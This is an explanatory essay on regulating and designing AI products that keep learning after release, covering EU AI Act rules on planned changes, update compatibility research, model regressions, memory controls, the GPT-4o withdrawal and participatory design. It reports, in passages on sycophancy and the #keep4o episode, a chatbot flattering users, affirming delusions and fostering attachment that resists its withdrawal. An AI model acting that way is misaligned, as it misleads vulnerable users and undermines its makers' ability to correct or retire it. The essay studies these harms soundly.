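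AEGIS issues the alarm separately because a candidate and the version in use can fail independently. When the team supplied 100 badly distorted records, the candidate passed but the version in use failed on them, so AEGIS approved the replacement and raised the alarm. When they supplied 25,000 corrupted records, the candidate's sensitivity fell to 42.8%. AEGIS rejected it and raised the alarm again. A hospital in that situation can't rely on either version, so it needs a way to manage without the software.

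The researchers created these failures deliberately, so the results show that the rules work as programmed, but not how often such failures occur. In a more natural test, AEGIS had to detect when records came from a different hospital. It did so every time with batches of 500 patients or more, and raised no false alarms. It can detect a change in patients' data, but not a change in how those data relate to illness. The researchers describe all their thresholds as illustrative.

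### The European rule for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act applies a permitted range of changes to many products outside medicine. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it for certain uses, such as hiring, education or policing, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

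Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Such a change requires a new assessment.

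Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that time.

Article 15(4) addresses behaviour-use interdependence by requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system uses later. For example, if a hiring tool learns from the careers of people it helped to select, its provider would have to deal with the tool's lack of data on the people it screened out.

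*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe the planned changes. For most of the listed uses, the provider also does the assessment itself, whereas in the United States the FDA reviews the plan. A European company could therefore describe a vague range of changes and approve it without outside review until an authority investigates.

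None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. It also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for those products if other EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission must settle the details by August 2, 2027.

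In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to EU medical device law, as Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) describe in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. They welcome the idea, but note that manufacturers can include only changes they can anticipate. Legislators were still negotiating the proposal in August 2026.

### Updates that are hard to classify

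*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies the EU definition of substantial modification to hypothetical cases. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos. This is probably a substantial modification, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed. The retailer would also become the legal provider of the modified system and take on a provider's duties.

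Routine retraining is harder to classify. Suppose the retailer keeps the original purpose and periodically retrains the system on the latest 12 months of applications. The data are of the same kind, but the results may shift between demographic groups. For example, suppose one group makes up three-quarters of qualified applicants. The system might at first shortlist 80% of qualified applicants from every group, but after retraining shortlist 84% from that group and 68% from the rest. The overall rate is still 80% (0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 68), so a limit on the overall rate would not detect the change.

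Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned. If it had documented the retraining and set a maximum gap between groups, say 5 points, the new version would exceed that limit. If it had documented only "retraining on recent applications", it could argue that it had planned the change, although the system might still breach the Act's other requirements. Setting limits for separate groups makes the exception for planned changes much harder to abuse.

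Several small updates can also add up to a large one, so CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor changes has become a substantial modification. It adds that regulators would have to weigh these checks against the cost to companies, and advises them to leave routine updates alone as a rule. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series that includes the paper.

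In another case, the vendor of the hiring system replaces its underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and the accuracy of the rankings changes considerably. CERRE's answer again depends on whether the initial assessment provided for such a replacement. But a vendor can hardly describe how a model will behave before another company has built it. It could list tests that any replacement must pass, and these might be adequate for a narrow task like ranking applicants. They would be a weaker guarantee than tests for retraining the same model, because a new model may fail in ways that nobody thought to test. The safer reading seems to be that a change of model falls outside the allowed range unless the vendor has assessed that particular model.

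The most difficult case involves a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches for deterioration afterwards, and sounds an alert sooner for patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's estimates.

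A's vendor retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients. The update makes A more accurate for elderly people, and a plan declared in advance covers it. But B and C now receive different scores from the ones their vendors tested them with. Suppose C treats a risk above 10% as high. A patient who scored 12% under the old version of A might now score 8%, so C would wait longer before alerting a nurse. The new score may well be more accurate, but C's alert thresholds were set for the old scores, and nobody has checked whether they suit the new ones.

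Each vendor can show that it followed the rules, because A stayed within its plan and the others changed nothing. The range applied to each product separately, but the danger came from how the hospital had connected them. Before A's update goes live, someone would have to list the systems that use A's scores and replay past cases through the whole chain. The hospital is best placed to do this, but A's vendor would have to tell it about the update in time. CERRE finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies should notify one another of such changes.

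Testing an update can also raise a legal problem. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. If a vendor A/B tests a new version of a high-risk product on some of its users, an authority might treat this either as development or as the release of a modified system. CERRE wants official guidance on where one ends and the other begins, since companies often discover risks by testing with real users.

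### Liability and machinery

A manufacturer may still have to pay for harm even if its product stays within the permitted range. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control. According to the directive's preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

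The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, and the Digital Omnibus also amended it. As adopted in 2023, it requires manufacturers to design self-evolving control systems so that a machine cannot act outside its defined task and movement space. For example, a robot arm may learn to stack boxes faster, but not to reach across its safety barrier. The regulation also has its own definition of substantial modification, which CERRE describes as similar to the one in EU guidance on product safety.

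### The argument over locking

When a model is locked, doctors know that they are using the version the regulator examined, and the same scan will give the same result next month. If something goes wrong, investigators can reproduce the error by running the same input again. Locking also means that no one has to predict what the model might learn.

Liu and Yu think China's strict reviews keep out systems without adequate evidence. They point out that many models perform worse in hospitals than in research, and that few are approved. But they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that the Chinese approach makes devices safer, and a low number of approvals could also mean that useful devices are being kept from patients.

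Locking a model guarantees that it gives the same answer to the same input, but known faults persist until the next approved version. A locked model can also become less accurate over time, and Freyer and colleagues mention shifts in patient populations, clinical practice and measuring conditions as causes. This decline is easy to miss. Afdideh and colleagues cite research on the FDA's database of adverse events, which does not capture gradual deterioration because that is not a reportable event.

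Manufacturers may also lock a model for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Freyer and colleagues, who include a Philips employee, the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead companies to sell a static model in Europe. If so, a rule meant to make changes safe can discourage manufacturers from fixing faults.

If a device needs an update only a few times a year, its manufacturer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by keeping the model locked while doctors use it and releasing tested versions under a plan, as IMVARIA did. Results stay reproducible between updates, and the manufacturer can correct faults without waiting for another review.

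The case for locking is stronger for automatic learning, in which no person checks each version. AEGIS needed batches of about 500 patients to detect every change of hospital. A device that updated itself after each patient could change hundreds of times before a similar monitor had enough patients to react reliably.

### Can an open-ended assistant have a permitted range?

All these rules compare a new version with an assessed baseline. CERRE notes that general-purpose assistants usually have no such baseline, because nobody has carried out a conformity assessment that defines their intended purpose. If a company gives all its staff a chatbot and the personnel department starts using it to compare job applicants, it is unclear whether the company has turned the chatbot into a high-risk system. An agent that plans its own work could take on such a task without anyone deciding it should.

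A vendor would struggle to write a US-style plan for a chatbot. It could specify a procedure, such as "retrain monthly on users' ratings", but that gives almost no indication of how the chatbot will behave afterwards. Freyer and colleagues conclude that change plans do not accommodate open-ended adaptation even in medicine, where the uses are far narrower. Memory makes the problem harder because the limits would have to hold for every user's personalised version.

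A vendor can still set limits on particular behaviours, although these can't protect users from faults that nobody has identified. For instance, it could require that the rate at which a new version agrees with users' false statements never exceed the first release's rate by more than 2 percentage points, both for simulated users with long memories and for empty accounts. Cursor's release tests are similar, although the company sets and applies them itself.

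Limits on actions are easier to enforce. Ordinary software can stop an agent from spending more than $50, deleting files or sending data outside the company, whatever its model or memory has learned. But these controls don't prevent harmful conversation, because a chatbot needs no special permission to tell someone with paranoid delusions that they are right. For that kind of harm, the vendor has to rely on tests of behaviour, which cover only the situations its testers have thought of.

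## Telling users about changes and letting them undo them

A new version can pass all its vendor's tests and still be dangerous, because a product's safety also depends on what its users know about it. People who work with a product for months learn where it makes mistakes and check its work there. If an update changes where the product makes mistakes, they keep checking the old places and can miss the new mistakes.

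Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make mistakes she didn't make before, even though the software is more accurate overall.

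### How a better model can give worse results

Bansal and colleagues tested this idea with an online game. Paid workers sorted 150 objects into defective and sound ones with help from an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned them nothing. The researchers set the true answers at random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects. The only thing workers could learn was when Marvin made mistakes, for example on blue squares.

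Marvin started with 80% accuracy, at which a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). After 75 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For another group, the updated Marvin also failed on objects it used to get right. These workers earned less, because they had to learn again when Marvin was likely to be wrong.

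*Update compatibility* is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

Suppose that the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one 85, but they share only 70.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
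| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. This is hardly better than chance, because two versions with unrelated errors would both be right in about 68 cases (0.80 × 0.85 × 100). The user meets ten new errors, all in cases where they had learned to trust the old version.

At Marvin's pay rates, a user who has learned the old version perfectly accepts its 80 correct answers, does the other 20 cases by hand and earns $3.20. If the user keeps the same habits after the update, the 70 cases that both versions get right earn $2.80 and the ten new errors lose $1.60. That leaves $1.20, which is $2.00 less than before the update. A user who learned the new version perfectly would earn $3.40, only 20 cents more than before. After 100 cases handled with old habits, the user would therefore need 1,000 cases with the new ones to make up the loss,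 and a vendor that updates often may change which cases the AI gets wrong before then.

The score weights all errors equally, so a vendor would have to examine dangerous ones separately. Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter standard for an individual user: the new version must be right in every case where that person trusted the old version and it was right. This standard suits a product with personal memory, because each user has learned to trust a slightly different version.

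### Training a model to avoid new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of the previous version. To show the effect, Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then trained replacements on 5,000. The models predicted whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would default or a patient would die in hospital. Every replacement was better overall, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the replacement also got right, ranged from 76% down to 40%. The lowest figure was for a simple statistical model of hospital deaths. Few vendors multiply their data by 25 in one update, so these figures are probably worse than usual.

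The remedy is to add a penalty to the loss that training minimises:

new loss = L + λ × s × L.

L is the new model's ordinary loss on an example, and s is 1 if the old version got that example right and 0 if it didn't. The developer chooses λ. At λ = 1, an error on an example the old version got right counts twice as much as an error on one it got wrong.

As λ rises, compatibility at first improves with little loss of accuracy. Raising λ further makes the new model noticeably less accurate, because it loses some improvements in order to keep the old model's correct answers. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. This worked less well, partly because the new model copied the old one's mistakes along with its correct answers.

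*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models and counted negative flips, which are cases that change from right to wrong. Replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 barely changed accuracy on a sentence-completion test (72.7% to 72.9%), but 10.3% of all questions were negative flips. Compatibility, the share of Llama 1's right answers that Llama 2 also got right, was therefore about 86%.

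The method trains a small set of additional weights for the new model. Training keeps this model close to the ordinary new version on tokens it predicts correctly, and moves it towards the old version on tokens it gets wrong. In the Llama update, negative flips fell from 10.3% to 6.1% and accuracy rose to 79.5%, perhaps because the model combined what both versions had learned.

The method works best when the two versions are about equally accurate. In one update, the old model solved only 3.4% of a set of mathematics problems. Training the new model towards the old one reduced the new model's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0% and prevented almost no negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the new model may inherit the old one's biases, but they didn't test for this.

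They would also like the new version to give the same wrong answers as the old one where it can't correct them, since users may have found ways to work around them. That makes sense for harmless errors, but a vendor shouldn't preserve a dangerous one just because people are used to it.

### What averages hide in recent models

Newer and larger models have the same problem. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. As a check, they shuffled the version labels and found no changes.

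| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
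| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, the newer version did worse on some questions, even where the average rose. In mathematics, 5.6 Sol was less reliable on 15% of the problems for someone used to GPT-5.5, but on only 5% for someone who switched directly from GPT-5.4.

Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often gave a mixture of right and wrong answers, so routine tasks would probably change less. Some of the decline was also superficial, since the 3.9-point fall in following instructions almost disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A human reader might not care about those differences, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

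Individual users can hardly detect such changes by asking a question again. *Beyond the Mean* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared versions of small open models by asking each question ten times. It reports that asking once would have missed 42% of the questions where the model had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those where it had not.

A vendor could keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested this with small open models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version. Accuracy clearly improved in only one of three cases, by 1.8 percentage points. The old version corrects some new errors, but it also repeats mistakes the new one fixed. No single warning sign, such as the new model's low confidence, worked for every task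 and update, so vendors can't rely on this method to protect users from new errors.

### Microsoft's guidelines for products that change

Three of the Marvin experiment's researchers also worked on *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), a set of 18 design rules from Microsoft. Seven cover how a product behaves over time, and five of those bear directly on learning and updates. For each of the 18 rules, testers found products that broke it.

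| Guideline | A fault that a tester reported |
|---|---|
| 13. Learn from user behavior | A navigation app kept suggesting a congested route that the user always avoided |
| 14. Update and adapt cautiously | One click on a camera replaced all of a shop's tennis recommendations with electronics |
| 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | A social network didn't make clear how likes and unfollows would affect the feed |
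| 17. Provide global controls | Users could only switch an email filter on or off |
| 18. Notify users about changes | Music recommendations felt different every week, with no explanation |

Amershi and colleagues began with 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research, and reduced them to 20 guidelines. Eleven team members tried these on 13 products and features, and the team then merged, split or dropped some, leaving 18. Next, 49 design practitioners examined 20 popular products, from shops to voice assistants, and reported 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. The team then reworded nine guidelines, and 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

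This process showed that designers can understand the guidelines and recognise them in many kinds of product, but it didn't test whether products that follow them cause less harm. The researchers planned the exercise to take about an hour, and some testers said they couldn't judge cautious updating in a single session. The team also dropped a rule about being especially conservative at the beginning because nobody could see it at work in an interface, though that rule might be among the most useful for a learning product.

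Some of the guidelines also conflict, because the more complex the model that learns from a user's behaviour, the harder it is to tell the user what a click will change. Guideline 18 is also narrow. Its explanation mentions only new or updated capabilities, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI failed to announce, mattered because it changed the chatbot's manner.

### Do people notice and understand updates?

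A change in the interface may reveal very little about a change in behaviour. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a daily test of several chatbots on the same political questions. In late September 2026, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new version of its service. The most visible sign was that "incognito mode" became "Temporary chat". The chatbot's average score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and its comments became almost three times as long. Mistral's release notes mentioned the move, but users who saw only the interface would have had little reason to expect more cautious answers.

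Unannounced changes can also surprise developers who build on a vendor's model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code written by one of Anthropic's models passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the model, but they ran only a small manual check, and ordinary randomness in a model's answers could also explain the result.

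Even a clear notice may not help people judge an update. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants trained an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software then replaced it with whichever of several pre-trained agents best matched the corrections. This happened five times, and the researchers told participants that a replacement could be worse.

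One group received only a text notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new agents side by side and could reject the new one. They saw the agents on the grid where they had given feedback, on a random grid, or on a grid chosen because the two agents' scores differed most there. The last method made people significantly better at telling whether an update had helped, particularly when it had made things worse, and less likely to assume that their feedback had improved the agent.

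A chatbot vendor could similarly show users pairs of answers from the old and new versions, including some that got worse. Participants in the grid game could recognise a bad move because they knew the scoring rules, but users who compared the flattering version of GPT-4o with its predecessor preferred the flattering one. Side-by-side examples can therefore reveal a change without showing people that it is harmful. In those cases, the notice should also explain the risk.

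A visible change of model may at least prompt people to experiment again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and suggests that a new model can restart the experimenting people do when they first use a chatbot. These people had chosen to switch, whereas someone whose model changes without notice has no such cue to experiment.

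Notices also become less useful as updates become more frequent. Cursor's update cycle can be as short as five hours, which would mean almost five notices a day, and few programmers would read them. A more practical approach would be to notify users when the product differs by a certain amount from the version they last heard about, even if each update was small.

### Control over memory and training

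The products give users more direct control over stored memory, but users start few of the changes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories stored by ChatGPT and found that users had explicitly requested only 84 of them (4%). *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly reports that the system started 95.4% of 7,051 memory updates by itself.

OpenAI's help page told users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers" and explained that they could teach it something by saying so. The company's documentation also disclosed that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, but the help page emphasised explicit requests, which were less common. A user who had never asked ChatGPT to remember anything might reasonably assume there was nothing to review.

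Earlier research reviewed in *What should AI forget?* (2026) suggests that many people have an incomplete idea of what AI systems remember and how it affects later answers, and often misunderstand what deletion does. Users judged chatbots with memory more favourably when they could see what was stored. Visible memory may therefore be good for business as well as for user control, although these judgements don't show whether people correct the notes they see.

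Deletion also does less than users might expect, since the memory systems that Xie and colleagues tested almost always failed to forget correctly. A "delete" button can make users believe that information is gone while the product still uses it. Until vendors can trace what they have derived from a memory, an honest interface would tell users which copies remain and whether those copies can still affect answers.

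People want different controls over what an AI remembers. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes interviews with users of AI companions. One user, who had unwelcome experiences with memory every three or four days, wanted the chatbot to ask before using what it remembered. Another preferred a list where they could mark facts as wrong or outdated, and others talked about inspecting, changing or deleting memories. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), one participant suggested letting users block certain memories and restore them later, since a memory that is painful now may be welcome in a year.

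This kind of block is easier to reverse than deletion and may be safer when a user is upset. Asking permission every time would interrupt conversations, but a product could ask only about sensitive subjects such as health or a former partner. Even with all of these controls, users still have to find and fix problems one memory at a time, and someone whose chatbot has become sycophantic may not notice anything wrong.

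Opting out of training gives even less protection, since people who opt out still receive the model trained on everyone else's data. And if careful users opt out more often than others, a larger share of the ratings will come from people who are less likely to notice a fault.

Only the vendor can undo retraining, so the closest users can come is choosing which version of the model to use. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to "pin" their software to a named model version where they can, and to rerun their tests before moving to another. Xu and Wu point out that this gives developers time to prepare, but only until the vendor retires the old version. Most consumers have no test suite, and they choose between versions by how the answers feel.

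### When users want the old version back

In August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, many users objected under the slogan #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), they described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors cold and soulless. OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would end developers' access to it that February.

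The complaints had different causes. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and compared the old model to a friend. An English-speaking user complained that the new version reasoned poorly and contradicted itself. Both asked for a choice of models. Better compatibility or a fix might have resolved the second complaint, which was about reliability, but compatibility scores don't measure the kind of loss the first user described.

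Many people also objected to how OpenAI had managed the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. About 30% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI's response, and almost 10% were about users' rights and the limits of a company's power to change a model. Others discussed notice periods, how quickly OpenAI withdrew the model and whether the replacement was ready. The posts came from people in a campaign, so they show what upset those users but not how many ChatGPT users felt the same.

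A vendor can cause similar grief without replacing a whole model. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, which the company saw as a change to one feature. Users experienced it as the death of their companion, according to a case study cited in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), and many felt betrayed.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new models, recommends that vendors keep established models available during a transition where possible. This is sensible advice for a reliable model that people use for work, because they can compare the two versions on their own tasks and learn the new one's errors before they depend on it.

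### When keeping an old version is unsafe

GPT-4o is a harder case because the qualities some users missed were similar to the ones that made it dangerous. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

Leaving the choice to users is therefore a problem, because those most attached to a flattering model are the most likely to keep it, and they may include the people it harms most. If those people stayed with the old version, the vendor's average figures for the new one would improve even though the people at risk had not benefited.

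This doesn't justify switching a model off overnight. Someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support may be badly shaken by its sudden disappearance, even if the replacement is safer. A notice period reduces that harm but prolongs exposure to the old version, so the vendor should extend it by a week only if

distress avoided by the extra week > harm the old version causes in that week.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version causes five more serious incidents a week than the new one. If a first week of notice prevents 20 cases of serious distress, a second week eight and a third week three, the vendor should give two weeks, because a third would allow more incidents than the cases of distress it prevented. If the old version caused 30 more incidents a week, the vendor should withdraw it immediately and help the people who lose it. Real vendors would have only rough estimates,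 and they would need to measure harm among attached users separately because an average over all users could hide it.

Vendors can also offer limited access to an old version. They could close it to new users, turn off its memory, or keep it for narrow jobs such as summarising documents but not for companionship. Any restored version needs new tests, because nobody has tested it with memories that a newer model wrote or with users whose habits have changed.

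## Participatory design as work that continues during use

Notices, memory controls and a choice of versions let people respond to an update after the vendor has made it, but give them no say in what the product should learn, which reactions should count as rewards, or what its safety limits should be. Some researchers in participatory design argue that the people affected should share in these decisions for as long as they use the product.

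### From union projects to design during use

In the late 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions feared that computers would replace skilled workers or reduce their work to routine. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) recount that the researchers who joined the unions proposed treating the computer as a tool for skilled workers to use, instead of a system they had to fit into. The unions were strong enough to negotiate over how employers introduced the machines, so workers' views carried more weight than answers to a customer survey do.

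Participatory design lost some of its political purpose as it spread. Large American corporations adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office technology at lower cost. *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that participants did not have to benefit, and that the process was very unlikely to give them power.

Early projects often concentrated on a single system. Later researchers turned to *infrastructuring*, which means building lasting arrangements that let people keep designing a product while they use it. These arrangements can include meetings, budgets and agreed standards as well as software. In *design after design*, people use them to change a product whose designers deliberately left parts of it open.

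A hospital that buys software for planning nurses' shifts might also pay a group of nurses to meet every month and keep a programmer available to act on what they decide, which is infrastructuring. Some months later, nurses on one ward might start using a spare comment field to mark colleagues who are recovering from illness and shouldn't work two nights in a row. When the group discusses this and the programmer turns it into a proper rule that nobody could have written into the original specification, they are doing design after design.

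### Co-performance, or how people adapt to a thermostat

In *Co-performance*, Kuijer and Giaccardi (2018) use the title term for how people and devices carry out an everyday practice together, such as cooking or heating a home, with each changing in response to the other. A device can perform part of the practice, but only people can judge whether the result is appropriate.

Kuijer and Giaccardi's example is a century of home heating in Britain. People used to add coal to a fire in batches, and the fire went out by itself. Gas pipes and valves could supply fuel day and night, and households slowly came to think it normal to heat a home while everyone was out or asleep. In 1961, British design guidelines for social housing still assumed the heating would be off at night. By 2018, the EU's ecolabel rules for thermostats accepted homes that never fell below 16°C. Kuijer and Giaccardi acknowledge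 that gas was only one cause, and that their account of exactly how the habit formed is somewhat speculative.

If someone leaves a door open, a thermostat keeps the heating on, which burns more gas, whereas a person might close the door. Residents can overrule the thermostat or get used to it. If they get used to it, their idea of a properly heated home changes, and engineers build the new idea into the next generation of thermostats. This is behaviour-use interdependence over decades, and for most of that time it involved no machine learning.

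The heating example suggests a problem with asking users whether a learning product is still acceptable. After a year of adapting, people may be content with behaviour they would have rejected on the first day. A vendor that surveys only current users is then judging the product by a standard the product helped to change. Before release, the vendor could record what people consider acceptable, and it could also survey newcomers regularly.

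van Beek, Giaccardi and colleagues (2023), in *The everyday enactment of interfaces*, used the idea of co-performance to study 11 Dutch households with smart-home technology. They looked for moments when a routine broke down because the home did something its residents found inappropriate, and found that residents responded by rearranging how they and the technology did things together. The researchers therefore advise designers to treat such breakdowns as opportunities instead of trying to remove them all. That is reasonable when the lights come on in the wrong room, but a breakdown in an insulin pump is something to prevent.

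Kuijer and Giaccardi also warn of an imbalance of power. A few professionals decide what a thermostat treats as normal, and their assumptions apply in very many homes. The assumptions fail most often for people with unusual lives, or during events such as an illness or an unexpected party.

### The argument for continuing design

Stoimenova and Price combined these ideas in their 2020 article on designing with AI. Their argument has four steps:

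1. A learning system solves a *tame* problem, which has a definite set of possible solutions and clear rules for telling right answers from wrong ones.
2. When people start to use the system, it enters a *wicked* problem, in which the people affected have conflicting values and no final test can show that a solution is correct.
3. Users go on designing the system by using it.
4. Designers must therefore build social, organisational and technological arrangements for design that continues after release.

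Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced the terms "tame" and "wicked" in the 1970s in writing about social planning. Stoimenova and Price use a project by Microsoft Research and Duke University to show how a tame problem can become wicked. The project looked for early signs of Parkinson's disease in a search engine's records, including tremors in cursor movement and searches about symptoms. Predicting who has the disease is a tame problem because each prediction is either right or wrong. Offering the test to people at home raises questions without right or wrong answers, such as who should tell someone that they may have an incurable disease, what the doctor's role should be, and what support the family needs.

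Training a learning system is a tame problem, because the loss shows which of two sets of weights is better. But someone must first decide what the loss measures, and that is a wicked problem. When Meta decided to reward answers that earned hearts, it took a position on what a good conversation is, and reasonable people could have disagreed with it before the chatbot answered anyone. The people affected therefore need a say in choosing the reward as well as in judging the results.

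The claim that the problem becomes wicked in use is convincing for the Parkinson's test, but some parts of safety have clear answers. Testers can check whether an agent booked the flight, for example. Rittel and Webber also described every attempt at a wicked problem as a "one-shot operation", whereas a vendor can restore an earlier model. The description still applies to the users, who may keep the habits they formed under the newer version, as people did on X.

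Stoimenova and Price offer two further examples in which a prediction method caused social harm: the spread of false news through Google and Facebook in 2016 and 2017, and racial bias in an algorithm that American courts used widely. The article gives no evidence that the courts' algorithm changed through use, so that example does not show users reshaping a system.

### Is a user who skips a song designing?

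Spotify listeners are the article's main example of users who design. By choosing which songs to play, for how long and how often, a listener "implicitly instructs" the service to adapt. The listener changes the product, but whether this counts as designing depends on how designing is defined.

Someone may skip a song because they heard it that morning or because the phone rang. They usually don't know what the skip will change, and they haven't compared that change with alternatives. Spotify's engineers decide whether a skip means "never again" or "not now". *Power to the People?* sets a minimum condition for participation that most skips don't meet: "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating."

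*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) aptly describes what users contribute to a product as work. People who drive with Google Maps open produce the data used for its traffic predictions, mostly without thinking about it. People who pick out photographs to prove that they are human are somewhat more aware that they are labeling images. Both groups improve a company's product, usually without pay and often without having agreed to do so.

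Elmqvist and colleagues use the broader meaning. They call interaction with AI a "participatory data practice" because what people type, upload and correct helps determine how the system behaves. But they also want users to help decide what counts as suitable input and when to delegate a task to the AI, and a person who only skips songs does neither.

A user comes closer to designing when they know that an action will change the product, intend the change, and can see and reverse the result. Writing a standing instruction meets these conditions. So does pressing a "don't play this artist" button, if the service lists the blocked artists and lets the listener unblock them.

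If every user reaction counts as design, a company can present millions of clicks as public participation in its decisions and could blame users for the results. The people who sent racist messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay would count as its designers, although Microsoft had decided that it would learn from strangers.

The rest of the argument depends only on the weaker claim that use changes the product in ways its makers did not choose. If that is so, someone has to keep examining the product and deciding what to do about the changes.

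### Unfinished products and fixed limits

In infrastructuring, designers deliberately leave a product incomplete so that it can accommodate events nobody anticipated. Setting a permitted range of change does nearly the opposite, because it fixes limits before release. European law adds to the conflict, since acting on even an excellent suggestion from users of a high-risk system could count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment.

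Participatory design can continue during use alongside safety limits if participants can directly change only what lies within those limits. Customers and staff of the online shop, for example, could change what its agent asks first and when it hands over to a person, but not the size of a refund. They could also propose changes to the limits, but the vendor would put those through a slower process with separate tests.

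It would often make sense to treat requests for stricter limits differently from requests for looser ones. Suppose night-shift workers tell the maker of the notification app that even 12 messages a week disturb their sleep. The maker can lower the limit to eight at once and study the effects afterwards. If other users want 20, the maker should assess the risk first. This rule doesn't suit every product, since a stricter limit on medical alerts could cause a nurse to miss a patient who is getting worse.

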